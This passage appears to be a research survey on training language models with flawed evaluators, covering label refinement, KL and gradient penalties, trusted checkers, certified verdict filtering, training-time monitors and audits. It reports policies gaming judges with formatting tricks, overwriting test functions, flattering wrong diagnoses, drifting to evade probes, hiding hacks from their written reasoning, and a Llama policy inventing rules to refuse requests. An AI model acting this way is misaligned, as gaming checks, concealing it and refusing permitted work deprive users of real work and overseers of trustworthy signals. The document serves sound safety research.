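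After an initial period, their method replaces a label with the policy's majority answer if the share of rollouts that give the majority answer is rising over time and the current majority answer is the one that has won most often so far. Suppose the same answer gets three, four, four, five and six votes out of eight in successive passes through the data. The line of best fit rises by about 9 percentage points per pass, so the answer could replace the label. The method uses rollouts that training needs anyway and adds negligible overhead.

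The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, with wrong labels on 10% to 90% of them. When half the problems had inactive wrong labels, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. At a noise rate of 10%, the gain was only 0.4 points. Averaged over all noise rates, the gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones.

These results may not extend to a fixed dataset with wrong answers that the policy already favours. The team created each active label during training by taking a wrong answer from the policy's current rollouts. If the label changes from one pass to the next, no single wrong answer gets steady reinforcement. A fixed wrong label could become the majority answer and grow more common, as wrong answers can in majority-vote training. It would then meet both conditions. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the correct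 answer starts out more likely than the wrong label.

### Improving demonstrations instead of the policy

When evaluators can only compare two outputs, and often pick the wrong one, developers may get more from these comparisons by using them to clean up the training data. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested this on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. A small model wrote flawed demonstrations, and a larger model trained to imitate them became more accurate than the small model but copied some of its mistakes.

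A second small model then made unreliable comparisons, which the team used in two ways. The usual one was direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method that trains the policy on the compared pairs. The other was iterative label refinement, in which the small model compared each demonstration with an alternative written by the larger model, and the team replaced the demonstration if the small model preferred the alternative. The team then trained the larger model on the updated dataset and repeated the process.

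DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Refining the demonstrations did better in all four combinations of task and models, though the gains were at most about 8 points. It also did better in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model in which people working under time pressure supplied the demonstrations and comparisons.

DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always right. When they were unreliable, the team could not find a good setting for the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A weak penalty let the policy learn the evaluator's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the demonstrations. Refinement allows large changes, and a single wrong comparison only adds one worse example to the dataset, but it requires a new round of training after each update of the data. The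 study compared refinement only with DPO, so it doesn't show that refinement would beat GRPO with a similarly unreliable judge.

### A few reliable checks

Policies that learn from their own majority vote can become certain of wrong answers, but limited outside information can prevent much of the damage. In *JURY-RL*, a system tries to prove the majority answer in Lean before rewarding it. Gupta and Joshi report that for three models, this matched training with the true answers on average across nine benchmarks, with scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one case. The system checks only one answer per group, but it must also translate the problem correctly into formal language, which makes the method hard to use outside mathematics.

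Another option is to obtain true labels for some of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the team targeted the problems that most needed them, but not when it chose problems at random. This makes sense because the majority answer is often already right, so many randomly chosen labels correct nothing. If the majority answer were wrong on 129 of 500 problems, 100 random labels would correct only about 26 of those errors, while perfect targeting would correct 100. These problems are hard to find without knowing the answers, since a policy can be confidently wrong.

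Even an inaccurate check can help if it only changes how much each answer counts in a majority vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used a tool to verify rollouts, and only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving approved answers more weight beat ordinary majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding all unapproved answers made the results worse. A precision of 30% is too low to rely on the tool alone, but it is still useful if only 10% of all answers are correct, because approval then triples the chance that an answer is right.

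Exploitable errors require more frequent checks. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, when an error-free evaluator was used on every tenth step, learning that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger word.

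## Limiting and detecting the damage

Developers who cannot fix an evaluator can still limit how much its mistakes change the policy. They can penalise large policy changes, use a trusted checker on some steps, leave doubtful verdicts out of the update, or watch for the policy exploiting the evaluator during training. Most of these safeguards also slow learning when the evaluator is right.

### Where a KL penalty stops the policy

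With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, often called a KL penalty, the policy settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for this point when the evaluator makes random errors. Let p again be the probability of a wrong output, and let L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The penalty changes p at the rate

−β p(1 − p)[L(p) − L(p_ref)],

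where β is the strength of the penalty and p_ref is the reference model's probability of a wrong output. This pull is zero at the reference and grows as the policy moves away. It cancels the push from the rewards where

β[L(p) − L(p_ref)] = −η (J / σ) p(1 − p).

The right-hand side has the opposite sign to J, so the policy ends with fewer wrong outputs than the reference model if J is positive, the same number if J is zero, and more if J is negative.

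In the earlier example, where the reference model solves a problem 40% of the time, the equation gives these final success rates for the original penalty and for one ten times as strong:

| False-positive and false-negative rates | J | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% each | 1.0 | 90% | 51% |
| 25% each | 0.5 | 77% | 45% |
| 50% each | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 75% each | −0.5 | 16% | 35% |

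The stronger penalty prevents most of the harm from the misleading evaluator, but also most of the gain from a good one. When J is negative, training doesn't improve the model at any penalty strength, so a developer with such an evaluator would do better not to train. Rad and colleagues advise estimating J early, because extra compute cannot help when J is zero or negative. They set the penalty to zero in their experiments, so these end points are predictions.

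A KL penalty also cannot distinguish an exploit from a correct answer. On the earlier hard prompt, wrong outputs with an accepted phrase are five times as common as correct ones. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty keeps that ratio, however strong the penalty is.

### Avoiding rewards that depend on small details

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty that does not tie the policy to its starting point. They argue that many exploits depend on a small detail, such as unusual formatting, so the reward drops quickly if the policy changes slightly. Two nearly identical answers should have similar true quality, so if a reward model gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that often produces such pairs is therefore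 in a region where the reward model is inaccurate.

To steer the policy elsewhere, the team subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)².

The gradient measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the software computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same rollouts. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that the policy moves towards flatter regions. In one experiment, the extra calculation lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generation took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

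The hardest test used a weak judge. The team trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model score their answers from 1 to 5. The judge could see the correct answer. The team also trained the same policies with a rule checker:

| Evaluator | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
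| Rule checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Weak judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Weak judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With no penalty, the smaller policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's scores rose while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The larger policy finished far below the 37.5% accuracy it had before training. The KL penalty prevented that collapse, but it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points when the rewards came from the rule checker. The gradient penalty did best in all four comparisons, though the policies trained with the judge still finished 15 and 8 points behind those trained with the rule checker.

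A summarisation experiment gives some support to the proposed mechanism. It used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement and periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and the training reward model's error fell as the gradient shrank. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary KL penalty. Simply weakening the KL penalty did not produce the same gain. However, the resets did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

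The theory applies less well to language. The proof concerns continuous actions and assumes that true quality changes smoothly, but changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The method could also favour an exploit that earns a high reward in many slightly different forms. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter such an exploit, but they warn that their penalty might then encourage hacking and that gradient size would be a misleading warning sign. The invented rules that a Llama policy used to justify refusing requests could be an exploit of this kind, since the policy adapted them to many different prompts. The team's largest policy had only 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method works on models that can find more elaborate exploits.

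### A trusted checker on some steps

Some developers have an accurate evaluator that is too expensive to use on every rollout. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with an error-free one. Using the error-free checker on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau in training into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

The policy usually kept triggering the error, but it learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every rollout, so the training steps it scored produced no update. From that point, the policy learned only from the error-free checker.

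The runs had up to 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, or up to 128,000 rollouts in total. A trusted check on every tenth step would cover up to 12,800 rollouts, and one on every second step up to 64,000. At six minutes per rollout, the time researchers spent on each proposal in *TASTE*, a person would need up to 1,280 or 6,400 hours, respectively.

Suppose a trusted check costs k times as much as generating a rollout and training on it. If the developer uses the trusted checker on a fraction f of the steps, the run costs about 1 + fk times as much as it would without those checks. When k is 10, checking every tenth step doubles the cost, and checking every second step raises it to six times the original.

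Once the faulty checker accepts everything, the model learns nothing from the rollouts it grades. On the one-in-ten schedule, each useful step then takes 10 + k units, while a step that uses only the trusted checker takes 1 + k. With a k of 10, that is 20 units compared with 11. It would make sense to stop using the faulty checker at that point, unless trusted checks require so many units that the wasted rollouts hardly matter. The experiment assumed a perfect trusted checker, which developers rarely have outside arithmetic and similar tasks.

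### Leaving out doubtful verdicts

Another option is to train only on verdicts that are likely to be right. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each verdict a confidence score. It uses verdicts with high scores, and uses those in a middle range only if a second verifier agrees with enough confidence. It leaves out the rest. Shrinking an update cannot correct its direction, so the method filters verdicts before setting the size of the update.

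A finite-sample certificate is a statistical guarantee, based on a limited number of labelled examples, that the share of harmful updates stays below a limit. An update is harmful if it makes a correct output less likely or a wrong one more likely. The developer lists some candidate confidence thresholds, runs each on a set of rollouts and records the decisions before looking at the correct labels. For each rollout, let b be 1 if the software used the verdict and 0 if it did not, and let h be 1 if it used the verdict and the update was harmful. With a limit of ρ, a candidate passes if

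average of (h − ρb) + √(log(3G / δ) / 2n) ≤ 0.

Here G is the number of candidates, n is the number of labelled rollouts, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the guarantees fails. The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. The certificate also sets a minimum coverage, which is the share of verdicts used, and a maximum number of calls to the second verifier. The software picks the candidate with the highest guaranteed coverage among those that meet all three conditions. If none does, it leaves out every verdict and the policy does not change.

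The team trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with a limit of 8%. Using every verdict gave 70.5% accuracy, with 9.1% of updates harmful. The certified method used only 41% of the verdicts and reached 74.1% accuracy with 7.0% harmful updates, but it required 1.16 times the resources. Using a similar number of randomly chosen verdicts gave 69.8% accuracy, so the improvement did not come from using less data. A stricter limit of 6% reduced the share of verdicts used to 30%.

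The gain from certification itself is less certain because the tables give two accuracies for an earlier version of the method, 73.3% and 74.1%, and the certified version also scores 74.1%.

The number of labels is a more serious problem. The average of (h − ρb) equals the coverage multiplied by the difference between the harmful share and ρ. For the reported result, that is 0.41 × (0.070 − 0.080), or about −0.004, so the margin must be smaller than 0.004. Even with a single candidate and a δ of 5%, this takes about 113,000 labelled rollouts. If none of the updates had been harmful, the same coverage would still have required about 1,900. The paper lists 512 calibration examples, which give a margin of at least 0.063. If those were all the labelled rollouts, the formula could not have certified this result, and the software should have left out every verdict, which guarantees safety only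 by preventing training.

A certificate also applies only to the kind of rollouts the developer tested. When Hu and colleagues applied one to a different set of arithmetic problems without recalibrating, 10.7% of the updates were harmful, about the same as when they used every verdict. In on-policy training, the rollouts change after each update. Renewing the certificate whenever the team generated new rollouts raised the cost to 1.47 times that of ordinary training, although accuracy rose to 75.3%.

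A low average rate of harmful updates also does not protect against an exploit that is rare at first. As the exploit spreads, the certificate becomes invalid, but detecting this requires a fresh set of labels.

### Monitors during training

A monitor checks for signs of exploitation instead of scoring the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors on Qwen3-4B in three settings. In a programming task, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In a medical chat, it could earn a partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in a biography task, it could raise its score by adding false details. Each experiment used ten random seeds. All the runs included a KL penalty, but the model still learned to hack in every unmonitored run on the standard set of programming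 problems.

One type of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a much larger language model that read the output. In the basic design, the training software subtracted a penalty when the monitor flagged a response, but in most of these runs the model still learned to hack.

The team compared these monitors with artificial ones that were given the right answer but made errors at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the artificial monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With the 90% monitor, a hack received an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. This supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors, since the policy could not learn when the artificial monitor would be wrong.

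The real monitors became less accurate as the policy adapted. In runs monitored by the judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. In runs monitored by the probe, the policy first relied on hacks that the probe had always missed, and later the policy's activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges that the policy had never trained against also fell, by 30% to 34%, so a second judge kept out of training is not a fully independent check.

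Judges that had performed similarly before training performed differently during it. The trained model finished with 19.4% accuracy on the programming problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. Asking the judge to reason first helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse.

Heavier penalties reduced hacking, but when the team doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them stopped the policy's activations from drifting away from the probe, but some runs still hacked. Easier problems also reduced and delayed hacking. On the easiest set, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and they began about 70 steps later on average. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

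For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues then flagged more responses, used easier problems and either chose a stronger judge or dropped the responses flagged by the probe. In the medical task, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points and eliminated the increase, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The results are encouraging for one small model, but the team knew in advance which loopholes to look for.

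The policies in that study wrote no reasoning before they answered. When a model does, its reasoning may reveal a hack that is hard to see in the answer, unless training penalises the model for mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

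A developer who counted only mentions of hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting hacks if developers keep it out of the reward.

### What to measure

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates at the start and end of training. This requires a trusted checker to examine a sample of fresh rollouts. The developer can also use this sample to estimate the true reward.

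Suppose that the evaluator accepts 60% of the current rollouts. The developer checks 200 accepted outputs and finds 30 wrong, then checks 200 rejected outputs and finds 10 correct. In every 1,000 rollouts, this implies:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Rejected | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 90/470, or 19%, and the false-negative rate is 20/530, or 4%, so J is about 0.77. The training reward is 60% and the true reward is 53%. If each rollout comes from a different prompt, the margin of error for the true reward is about three points. Checking accepted and rejected outputs separately matters most when one group is small, because a simple random sample might contain few examples of the error the developer is looking for.

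A gap between the training reward and the true reward is not necessarily a reason to stop training. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward without measurably harming the policy. A gap that widens from one audit to the next, with the training reward rising while the true reward levels off or falls, is a clearer warning. If the change is small, a developer can confirm it with another sample before stopping and returning to the last model saved before the rewards diverged.

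Auditing 400 rollouts at the start of a 500-step run and every 50 steps after that takes 4,400 checks, about a third as many as using the trusted checker on every tenth step. Audits every 50 steps may still be too infrequent. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Developers can run an extra audit when the training reward jumps, the outputs suddenly become shorter or the gradient grows, all of which they can detect without the trusted checker. They also need to read some outputs, because an exploit that appears in 1% of rollouts hardly changes the average reward.

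The trusted checker must also be able to detect the exploit, which gpt-oss-120b could not do with the Llama policy's invented rules. Training can also be stopped too early. In one of the arithmetic experiments, a policy that seemed to be collapsing began to recover after about 100 steps.

Even well-timed stopping can preserve only what the policy has already learned. In a test on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, based on how often the policy's answers beat reference answers during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final answers. With early stopping alone, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 26.3% to 44.2%, but that of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose only from 20.6% to 21.7%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy did not improve. When the team added the gradient penalty,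 the three policies reached 59.2%, 29.2% and 18.5%, respectively.
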